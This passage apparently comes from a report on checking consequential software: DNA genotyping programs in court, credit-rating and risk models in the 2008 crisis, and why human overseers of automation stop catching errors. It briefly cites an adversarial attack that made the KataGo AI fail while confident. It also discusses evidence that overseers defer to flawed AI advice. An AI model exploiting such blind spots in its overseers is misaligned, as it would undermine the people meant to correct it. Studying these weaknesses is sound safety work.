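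STRmix's developers think source-code review is a poor way to find errors, and the program's history partly supports them. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error had affected DNA evidence in criminal cases. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court in Pickett's case that the error had affected 60 cases, that 24 of them had needed new ratios, and that the program's errors had been found only through independent examination of the code. The court repeats a version of this in its opinion, but concedes elsewhere that testing had found the errors first. It also cites a news report in which the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same.

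Buckleton, answering for the developers in Caneiro's case, said that users had found every known error by using the program, not by reviewing its code. He said the errors had only minor effects on the ratio, that he knew of none that had affected a criminal proceeding, and that STRmix publishes a list of them. Lemieux found that cross-examination had shown Heimdahl's earlier account of recalculated ratios was inaccurate. Still, the Queensland error had been in the program for nearly three years before it became public, so testing had not found it quickly.

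The developers also have a good general argument. A test checks whether the mathematical model, the code and the laboratory's settings together produce sensible answers. Someone reading the code sees only one of these, and may miss a mistake in it. Heimdahl himself wrote that reviewers find most errors "through serendipity". A commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics concluded in 2016 that examining source code is not a useful way to establish facts in court, though it thought developers should provide the code if a court asks.

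Defence experts had two chances to review STRmix's code in Caneiro's case and found no critical flaw. One of them, Paul Martin, thought the code was reasonably well written. Adams could not get his copy to run during a three-day review, and Lemieux criticised him for not asking the developers for help. The State of New Jersey (2025) complained in its brief that most of the defence experts had never tried the program.

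The critics can reply that a program may behave well on every sample tested so far and badly on the next. Software often contains branches, such as "if the sum exceeds 0.97, drop this row". A tester who doesn't know about the branch has no particular reason to make a sample that triggers it, but someone reading the code can see it. KataGo's users similarly played years of ordinary games without learning that rings of stones could make it fail. Buckleton estimated that testing had covered 85% of STRmix's code, which would still leave 15% untested.

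Who chooses the tests also matters, because developers tend to test a program under the same conditions they thought of when writing it. For the most critical software, the engineering standard IEEE 1012 therefore calls for checkers who are independent of the developers in technical work, management and funding. Adams believed that STRmix belonged in this category because an error could deprive someone of their liberty. He thought STRmix came closer to meeting the standard than any other genotyping program but still fell short.

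Lemieux admitted the STRmix evidence. He reasoned that the standard is voluntary and that a genotyping program differs from an aircraft's autopilot because a jury considers the program's output before it can cause harm. This reasoning relies heavily on the jury. Jurors can consider whether the defendant had an innocent reason to touch the gun, but they have no way to notice that a program has dropped a locus. They have to defer to the program on that question, as do the judge and usually the analyst.

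STRmix can write out every step of its calculations, and Steven Myers, a criminologist at the California Department of Justice, found three coding errors by repeating those steps in a spreadsheet. His discovery fits neither side's account very well, because he didn't need the source code or a mixture of known composition. Lemieux rightly cited it as evidence that people can check STRmix's outputs, although elsewhere in the ruling he attributed every discovery of an error to tests on known mixtures. Repeating the steps would not reveal a bad model, since the spreadsheet would contain the same model. But it catches faulty arithmetic in the case before the court, which neither a validation study nor a code review is designed to do.

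### The Third Circuit's decision on TrueAllele

In the most important recent ruling, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that a jury could have heard TrueAllele evidence even though the defence had not seen the source code. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's ID. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on it, but TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

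Federal courts use the Daubert test, in which a judge considers whether a method can be tested, what its error rate is, what standards govern it, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether it is generally accepted. The method has to be reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, which is a lower bar than being correct. In the opinion, the judge found in the government's favour on all five points.

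To test TrueAllele, the defence had received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, the DNA profiles from the case, a computer running the program, and about 27,000 other profiles to try on it. Bove argues that the source code merely implements the algorithm, and that anyone who doubts the program can run experiments on it. This is a strong argument against the claim that Anderson was helpless. It is a weaker answer to the problem with FST, which was that the code differed from the published method.

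The government also cited 42 validation studies. Eight had been peer-reviewed, and Perlin, the government's expert, had helped write seven of those. The court answered that the peer reviewers were anonymous and independent. That helps, but reviewers generally judge the report of an experiment without repeating the experiment.

The headline false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000, came from a 2014 study that Perlin carried out with Virginia's forensic laboratory. He estimated the rate for manual comparison at 2% to 6%. In Pickett's case, the Appellate Division listed the study as one of real casework, in which nobody knew for certain who had contributed DNA. Researchers can still estimate false positives in such a study by comparing the evidence with people who almost certainly had nothing to do with the crime. This is a fair test of how often the software wrongly matches strangers,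 but it is much less informative about relatives.

Perlin put the chance of error at one in 146 trillion for a ratio as high as Anderson's. No experiment could confirm that rate. It can only be as reliable as the model used to calculate it, and it does not include the chance that a sample was swapped.

A defence expert said that software contains six errors per thousand lines on average. At that rate, the 170,000 lines that Perlin described in Pickett's case would contain about a thousand errors. Most might be harmless, and the defence could not point to one that changed a ratio. The expert had seen some of TrueAllele's code in an earlier case but identified no specific fault at the hearing. A protective order covered that review, and Anderson's lawyers had not asked for permission to use anything from it. The court dismissed the argument from average error rates as speculation.

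Much of the disagreement with Pickett is about whose opinion counts. In Pickett, the New Jersey judges included computer scientists in the relevant community. The Third Circuit limited that community to forensic DNA identification, because it worried that otherwise every science that uses software would need software engineers' approval.

The opinion leaves any remaining flaws to cross-examination at trial, but Anderson never had a trial. He pleaded guilty after the lower court ruled against him, but kept his right to appeal. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* reports that courts in Hawaii, New York and Louisiana have since relied on the lower court's ruling.

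### When programs disagree

Cybergenetics had also run the profiles from Anderson's gun through five other programs, and each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. A coding error in TrueAllele alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The comparison doesn't rule out a fault in the profiles, which all six programs received, and Cybergenetics, which ran it, had the most to gain.

Different programs can produce very different results from the same DNA evidence. William Thompson's *Uncertainty in Probabilistic Genotyping of Low Template DNA* (2023) examined a federal case involving both STRmix and TrueAllele. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the mixture, STRmix's by a factor of 24 and TrueAllele's by a factor of 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. Thompson compared the results locus by locus and traced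 the gap to differences in the models, the threshold for counting a peak as real, and the estimated share of DNA from each contributor. He also criticised a makeshift procedure that TrueAllele had used at some loci.

The gun example shows how small choices can compound. Suppose a second program treats drop-out as more likely and gives that row of the table a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.1. The ratio for one locus falls only from 15 to 10.5, but over eleven such loci it falls from 11 trillion to 176 billion, a 65-fold difference. Both results would still strongly implicate the suspect. With a faint sample, where many loci are close to neutral, the same kind of difference could put the two results on opposite sides of 1.

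Forensic scientists expect ratios to vary somewhat, which is partly why many laboratories translate them into verbal categories of support. Buckleton testified that STRmix has several procedures that favour the lowest ratio, which could explain why it sometimes gives less support than a rival program. Neither point explains the case Thompson studied. The two programs' results differed by a factor of at least 50,000, and a preference for low ratios should have made STRmix's result the more favourable to the defendant, but it was the less favourable. Both results supported the conclusion that he had not contributed DNA, but at least one was far off about the strength of that support, and even proof that he had not contributed would not show which.

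The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, published a draft review of research on DNA mixtures in 2021 and a final report in 2024. Another federal appeals court relied on the draft when it faulted a trial judge for admitting STRmix evidence without a hearing. As Bove points out, the final report dropped a concern about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. But it kept the finding that there was too little public data for outsiders to assess these programs. Bove replied that Daubert has never required an outside assessment. That may be correct as law, but outsiders still lack the data to make one.

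### Deciding when not to use the program

People can still help by recognising samples outside a program's tested range. Laboratories set limits for this purpose. Bode does not use STRmix on mixtures of more than four people, and Union County's laboratory makes no comparison with a contributor who supplied 2% of the DNA or less.

These limits are matters of judgement, and they change. At the hearing in Caneiro's case, a defence lawyer ran STRmix on a sample from which Bode's analyst had excluded one person by eye. The program gave that person a ratio of 9,730. The analyst was alarmed, but then found that Bode had, since the original test, stopped excluding people on the basis of a certain kind of ambiguous peak. The ratio was still too low for Bode to report, but the laboratory would no longer exclude the person.

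In March 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, lawyers who support the defence, explain in their summary, *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, that the judge did so because of gaps in what the laboratory was capable of testing, and because the government had not told the laboratory facts that it needed. Source code was not the issue. The government appealed, and the appeal was still pending when Hausman and colleagues filed their *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society* (2025) that December.

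They argue that the analyst compared the wrong hypotheses. A ratio that compares Johnston with a random stranger is of little use when his relatives are the people most likely to have left DNA on the comforter. Nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was there, since the comforter was his. The prosecution wanted the jury to infer an assault from the DNA, but genotyping programs don't calculate the probability that an assault occurred.

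## Financial risk models and credit ratings

A fund that trades shares by computer learns every evening how much its model has made or lost, but a model that rates mortgage bonds can go years without a real test, because nearly all such bonds pay while house prices are rising. Until a downturn, investors have to take the rating largely on trust, much as a jury does with a likelihood ratio.

Many investors had to defer to the ratings. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, cites a count of more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations that incorporated credit ratings. In one sample, 74% of American fund managers could not buy anything below a minimum rating. Three agencies issued the ratings: Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. Their scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA and A to BBB, and anything lower is known as junk.

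### Turning risky loans into safe bonds

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of mortgages. The issuer usually divides it into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting and otherwise pays $1. The issuer pools them and sells two tranches of $1. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time, which makes it much safer than either bond.

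The senior tranche is much riskier if the bonds tend to default together. For two bonds with default probability p and default correlation r,

chance that both default = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the senior tranche's risk from 1% to 1.9%. At a correlation of 1, the risk is 10%, the same as for a single bond, so pooling does not reduce it. Higher correlation moves losses from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the pool's average loss.

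For a large pool, someone has to estimate how often the loans will default together. According to MacKenzie, the agencies hardly modelled this for mortgage pools, and instead assumed very high default rates when testing the safest tranches. They did model it for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which at first divided pools of corporate bonds and loans into tranches in the same way. Between 2001 and 2004 all three agencies largely switched to rating CDOs with a model called the Gaussian copula. A simple version works like this:

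1. Draw a random number M from a bell curve to represent the state of the economy.
2. For each loan, draw another random number Z to represent the borrower's own luck.
3. Give each loan the score √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z.
4. Count the loan as a default if its score is below a cut-off. For a 5% default probability, the cut-off is −1.645.
5. Repeat many times, and count how often losses reach each tranche.

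The parameter ρ is the correlation between two loans' scores. When it is zero, the economy has no effect, and when it is 1, all the loans share the same fate. Suppose that a very large pool contains loans with a 5% chance of default, that half the money is lost on each default, and that the senior tranche covers losses beyond 12% of the pool. The senior tranche then loses money only if more than 24% of the loans default:

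| ρ | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 85 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 37 |

According to Fitch's historical figures, about one in 1,000 AAA corporate bonds defaults within five years. By that standard, the senior tranche would just about qualify for a AAA rating if ρ were 0.1, but would be more than ten times too risky if ρ were 0.2.

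### Pooling the pools

Issuers then applied the same procedure to the tranches. They bought middle, or mezzanine, tranches, typically rated BBB, from many mortgage securities, pooled them in a new kind of CDO, and sold new tranches, most of them rated AAA.

Coval and colleagues simulated a structure of this kind, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. The ordinary senior tranches were sturdy. When the bonds' default probability doubled from 5% to 10%, their expected payoff fell by only 0.01%. The re-pooled tranches were fragile. One started at AAA, dropped into the BBB range when the default probability rose to 7.5%, and lost half its expected payoff at 10%. Raising the correlation parameter from 0.2 to 0.4 took the same tranche from AAA to junk. (They call this parameter the pairwise correlation, but their results match a copula in which ρ is its square, so ρ rose from 0.04 to 0.16.)

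The fragility comes from pooling twice. In a large pool, the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so whether the mezzanine tranche fails depends almost entirely on M. If all the pools depend on the same national economy, their mezzanine tranches fail together, and pooling those tranches adds hardly any protection. The simulation assumed that defaults in different pools were uncorrelated, so even its alarming results understate the risk.

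The way the agencies were organised made this easy to miss. One group rated the mortgage securities. Another used those ratings to rate the CDOs with the copula, treating each mortgage security much like a corporate bond. MacKenzie argues that both groups gave credit for diversification, although the first rating already included most of the benefit because the mortgage pools were spread across the country.

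### Choosing the correlation

S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan, and Moody's used a similar number. There were too few past defaults to estimate the correlation reliably. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, S&P took 0.3 partly from its model of corporate debt, where it had chosen the number to keep results consistent with an older rule of thumb.

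Using the available data more carefully might have made matters worse. Losses on American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 gave an estimated average correlation of 0.06, which made 0.3 look cautious. House prices had kept rising through the mild recession in that period, so the data contained no evidence of how mortgages behave in a national housing slump.

Another interviewee said that assuming 0.5 would have made CDOs of mezzanine tranches unprofitable to issue. In about 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried modelling the underlying mortgages directly, out of curiosity, and got a correlation of around 0.8. They never wrote it up, because the method was crude and these CDOs were not their responsibility. The agencies did analyse the underlying loans when they rated CDOs built from other corporate CDOs. A single group handled those ratings from start to finish, and that market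 stayed much smaller. So a better check was possible in principle, though it would have taken far more computation for mortgages.

### Predicted and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities in S&P's CDO software in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007. (Subprime borrowers are those with poor credit.)

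| Rating | Assumed to default | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

The AAA tranches of the mortgage securities themselves mostly avoided default, although the agencies downgraded many of them. S&P had based those ratings on whether a tranche would survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. The worst errors were in the lower ratings, and the CDOs were built from mezzanine tranches.

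More than 80% of the mortgage-type CDOs issued in 2007 went into formal default, and the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses on such CDOs at $290 billion. Coval and colleagues report that in 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in these CDOs, and 14% of those initially rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 were eventually rated junk.

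Mortgages also defaulted far more often than anyone had assumed, so the correlation assumption was not the only mistake. One slump is not enough to determine how much of the error came from each source. Thousands of bonds failed, but all in the same economy, so they amount to little more than one observation for estimating the effect of M.

### Designing securities to pass

*The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes a market organised around the rating agencies' models. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, portrayed his job as creating structures that the agencies would approve and investors would buy. A Credit Suisse banker said "we created the investor" for the BBB tranches that nobody had wanted.

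Suppose two BBB bonds pay 2% and 3% above a benchmark rate, because traders consider the second one riskier. The rating model treats them alike. A CDO manager who buys the second bond collects an extra percentage point and can still sell just as many AAA tranches. Even if ratings had been right on average across all BBB bonds, they would have been too high for the ones that CDO managers had most reason to buy. The model had no aims of its own, and nobody had to hack it or give it false data. As with KataGo, its errors mattered far more once other people could choose its inputs.

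CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of mezzanine tranches, who often examined the records of individual mortgages, sometimes for up to a week, and could demand that an issuer remove loans they disliked. By 2005–6, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches, and buyers often had less than a day to review the loans. Some CDO managers tried to avoid the worst lenders. But they earned fees only if they completed the deal, and mezzanine tranches were scarce, so they ended up buying bonds they had complained about.

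The agencies had reason to be lenient, since issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. An S&P employee warned in a June 2005 email, published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, that "Screwing with criteria" to win a deal would endanger the whole company. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) think that some issuers shopped around for ratings, but note that two or three agencies rated more than 80% of tranches, which weakens this explanation. They give more weight to overreliance on statistical models that neglected nationwide defaults. A second rating offered little extra protection when both agencies assumed nearly the same correlation.

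Fraud doesn't explain everything either. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which built many of the CDOs, kept large amounts of the supposedly safest tranches and suffered some of the biggest losses. The FCIC concludes that they believed their own models.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Seeing results every day did not protect funds that traded shares by computer from large losses. Many of these "quant" funds bought shares that their models rated highly and bet against others, so that general market movements would have little effect on them. In the week of 6 August 2007, several had their worst losses ever. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, some prominent funds reportedly lost between 5% and more than 30%.

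*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to meet a demand from its lenders. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held. Those funds lost money, sold in turn, and pushed prices down further.

Borrowing made the cycle worse. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $500 million, and holds $600 million of shares. A 5% fall in the shares costs it $30 million, leaving $570 million of shares and $70 million of its own money. To return to $6 of shares for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $150 million, more than a quarter of what it holds. If ten funds with the same shares do this at once, prices fall again.

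The explanation is an inference from simulated strategies and published returns, since the funds' trades were secret. A later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used records of market transactions to date two bursts of selling, one on the morning of 1 August and another from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. A simulated strategy lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after. The models may therefore have been as good as ever at picking shares. They had left out the effect of many other funds owning the same shares, which years of profitable trading would not have revealed.

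The fund's managers could see within hours that something was wrong, but they could not tell from their losses whether to override the model. Selling would lock in the loss if the strategy was about to recover, but holding on with borrowed money could ruin the fund if other investors kept selling. The simulation favours holding on, but it did not include lenders who could demand their money back. A fund's published returns also do not show what the model would have earned without interference. Investigators have documented overrides in more detail at a bank, where managers dismissed their risk models' warnings.

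### Backtesting value-at-risk

Banks summarise the risk of their trading with value-at-risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $10 million, its model gives a 1% chance that it will lose more than $10 million tomorrow. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a test of these models in 1996. The bank counts how many times in the last 250 trading days it lost more than its VaR. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce 2.5 of them on average.

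The count puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone nothing happens. In the yellow zone the bank normally has to hold more capital, and the increase grows with the number of exceptions. In the red zone the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong. The last two columns show how often a model would land in each zone if exceptions on different days were independent.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model | Model with twice as many exceptions as it should have |
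|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.1% |

The test rarely rejects a good model, but a model that predicts half as many large losses as actually occur still has a 44% chance of passing, because a year is too short to measure the frequency of a 1% event well.

The test's other weakness is that it ignores the size of an exception, which more data would not fix. For example, a trader could sell insurance against a crash that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any given day, and collect a small premium on every other day. The 99% VaR is zero or less, which is correct because the chance of making money tomorrow is above 99%. The bank has a 78% chance of getting through the year without an exception. If the crash comes and bankrupts the bank, that counts as one exception, and the model stays in the green zone. The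 insurer AIG took roughly this kind of risk when it sold protection on mortgage CDOs, and wrote off $33.2 billion.

The Basel Committee has since moved its capital rules to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which does take the size of losses into account. Banks still have to estimate that average with a model, and 250 ordinary days provide little evidence about the worst ones.

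### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built positions so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The main public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

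The bank's systems did raise alarms. The investigators found that the portfolio repeatedly exceeded its risk limits and that staff reported this to management, according to a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). Managers largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Traders and analysts also criticized the risk measures as too pessimistic. After analysts concluded that the existing VaR model overstated risk, the bank approved a new one in January 2012. Reported risk fell by 50% overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the investigation.

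Even a year without exceptions would have been weak evidence that the old model was too cautious, because an accurate 99% model has about an 8% chance of producing none in 250 days. The new model, however, contained plain mistakes. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's own task force blamed a series of operational errors. In one, a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result.

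Another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion, and a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The eventual loss was close to that figure, partly by coincidence, because the model estimated how bad losses could get rather than forecasting them. Still, it gave the right order of magnitude while there was time to act. When exposure under another group of limits reached about 270% of the permitted amount, Ina Drew, who ran the office, agreed to raise the limit, saying that she did not remember it and that it was old.

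These overrides did not make the models more accurate, and they allowed the positions to grow. The managers could also choose among models, which can bias the result even if each model is unbiased. If two independent models are each equally likely to overstate or understate the risk, someone who always uses the lower figure will understate the risk three times in four.

### Effective challenge

Nine months before JPMorgan approved the new model, US regulators had told banks how to prevent such failures. SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011, called for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical review by competent people who did not stand to gain from the model and had enough authority to get it changed. JPMorgan's model reviewers did not stop a faulty model that suited the traders, so having reviewers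 was evidently not enough.

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, to be carried out by people with expertise, independence and the standing to bring about changes. It says banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and watch for several models relying on the same assumptions or data, a shared reliance that was a large part of the trouble with the CDO ratings. It also warns that a sound model can be risky if people misuse it.

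The guidance is less demanding in other respects. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if it takes extra care. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it was based on statistical theory, but its most embarrassing error was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

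The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that banks must still manage these systems under the general rules on risk. American Banker objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves, especially with agents. The regulators said they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned in July. For now, the guidance covers a conventional neural network that scores loan applications, but not a language-model agent that reads the same applications and decides which to approve.

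## Why human overseers stop checking

The managers in the London Whale case saw their models' warnings and dismissed them. Overseers can also fail because they have stopped looking. Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before hospitals bought AI.

### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes. When engineers automate such a plant, its operators keep the tasks that the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that people are badly suited to both jobs.

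Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy down a number without taking it in.

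Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice, and when an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong that demands more skill than usual. The operator also lacks the context that people who ran plants by hand got by arriving up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

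A Polish study that Sánchez reviews found possible signs of fading skill among doctors. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI that flags growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found a potentially precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the drop.

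Bainbridge's most troubling point for superhuman systems is that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. She calls this an "impossible task". That is too strong where checking is easier than deciding, as with multiplying two primes to confirm a factorisation, but it seems right where the checker would have to make the whole decision again. For such cases, she suggested that the computer should decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. A chess engine limited in this way would lose most of its advantage.

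### Attention, time and blame

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, which is poor monitoring of automation, and on automation bias. It attributes both largely to attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot whose autopilot has worked for hundreds of hours, for example, will sensibly attend to the radio first. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. The review also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

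Checking also takes time, and an overseer catches fewer errors per hour as the machine improves. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, and a five-minute check catches half of its errors. The overseer spends about 167 hours checking for each error she catches. If a new version errs a tenth as often, she spends about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year. Her employer can see the delay but may never learn about the errors she would have caught. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check.

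Fear of blame may push her the same way. If she overrides a machine that was right, she has to defend a personal decision. If she follows one that was wrong, she can say that she followed procedure. Let p be the probability, in her judgement, that the machine is wrong in this case. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should override only if

p × blame for wrongly following > (1 − p) × blame for wrongly overriding.

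If wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly following it bring equal blame, she overrides when p is above 50%. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, she overrides only when p is above 75%, so she will sometimes follow a machine that she thinks is probably wrong. The child-maltreatment hotline described earlier had a mild version of this incentive, since staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the risk score.

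The law may not blame people this unevenly. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Incentives can also favour overriding, as they did for JPMorgan's traders.

### When pairs beat the better partner

If overseers check badly, adding one to a good machine should often worsen the results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

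| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 |

The gain in creative tasks was not significantly different from zero, though it did differ significantly from the loss in decisions.

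In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the arithmetic of overriding, since the less accurate people are, the stronger the cue they need to improve on the machine. That is discouraging for the oversight of superhuman specialists, which are always more accurate than the people overseeing them.

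The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because researchers identify the better partner after seeing the results. A hospital choosing between its doctors and a new AI may not know which is better.

The loss also seemed to be fading. Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But the loss reappeared in an update that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked just 30 at each stage. Still, the two analyses had similar results despite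 sharing almost no studies. In the newer one, pairs did relatively better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task.

A more serious challenge concerns how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. It would be hard to learn when to trust a colleague under those conditions. Only ten of the papers included any feedback on outcomes. Human–AI pairs tended to beat the better partner when people received both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), but did worse when people received explanations alone (g = −0.31).

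The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and the true value could easily be zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If feedback does help, overseers who soon learn what happened, such as weather forecasters, have a chance to get better at overriding, while DNA analysts mostly don't get that chance.

### Doctors given flawed advice

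A trial in Pakistan shows that training can fall short as a remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors and left them unaltered for the rest. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

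Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the whole gap in reasoning scores came from the three cases with flawed advice, the second group scored an average of about 23 points lower on those cases.

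The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. As Sánchez points out, it can't show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done far worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors did worse than they would have unaided. Some of the gap between the groups may reflect good advice that one group didn't get.

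Doctors can also gain little from good advice. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Like the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight, the doctors with access left most of GPT-4's advantage unused. A course that only taught doctors to be suspicious of AI might make this worse.

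### Confidence, explanations and planted errors

Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. A confidence score also doesn't warn overseers when the AI is highly confident but wrong, as KataGo was against the ring attack.

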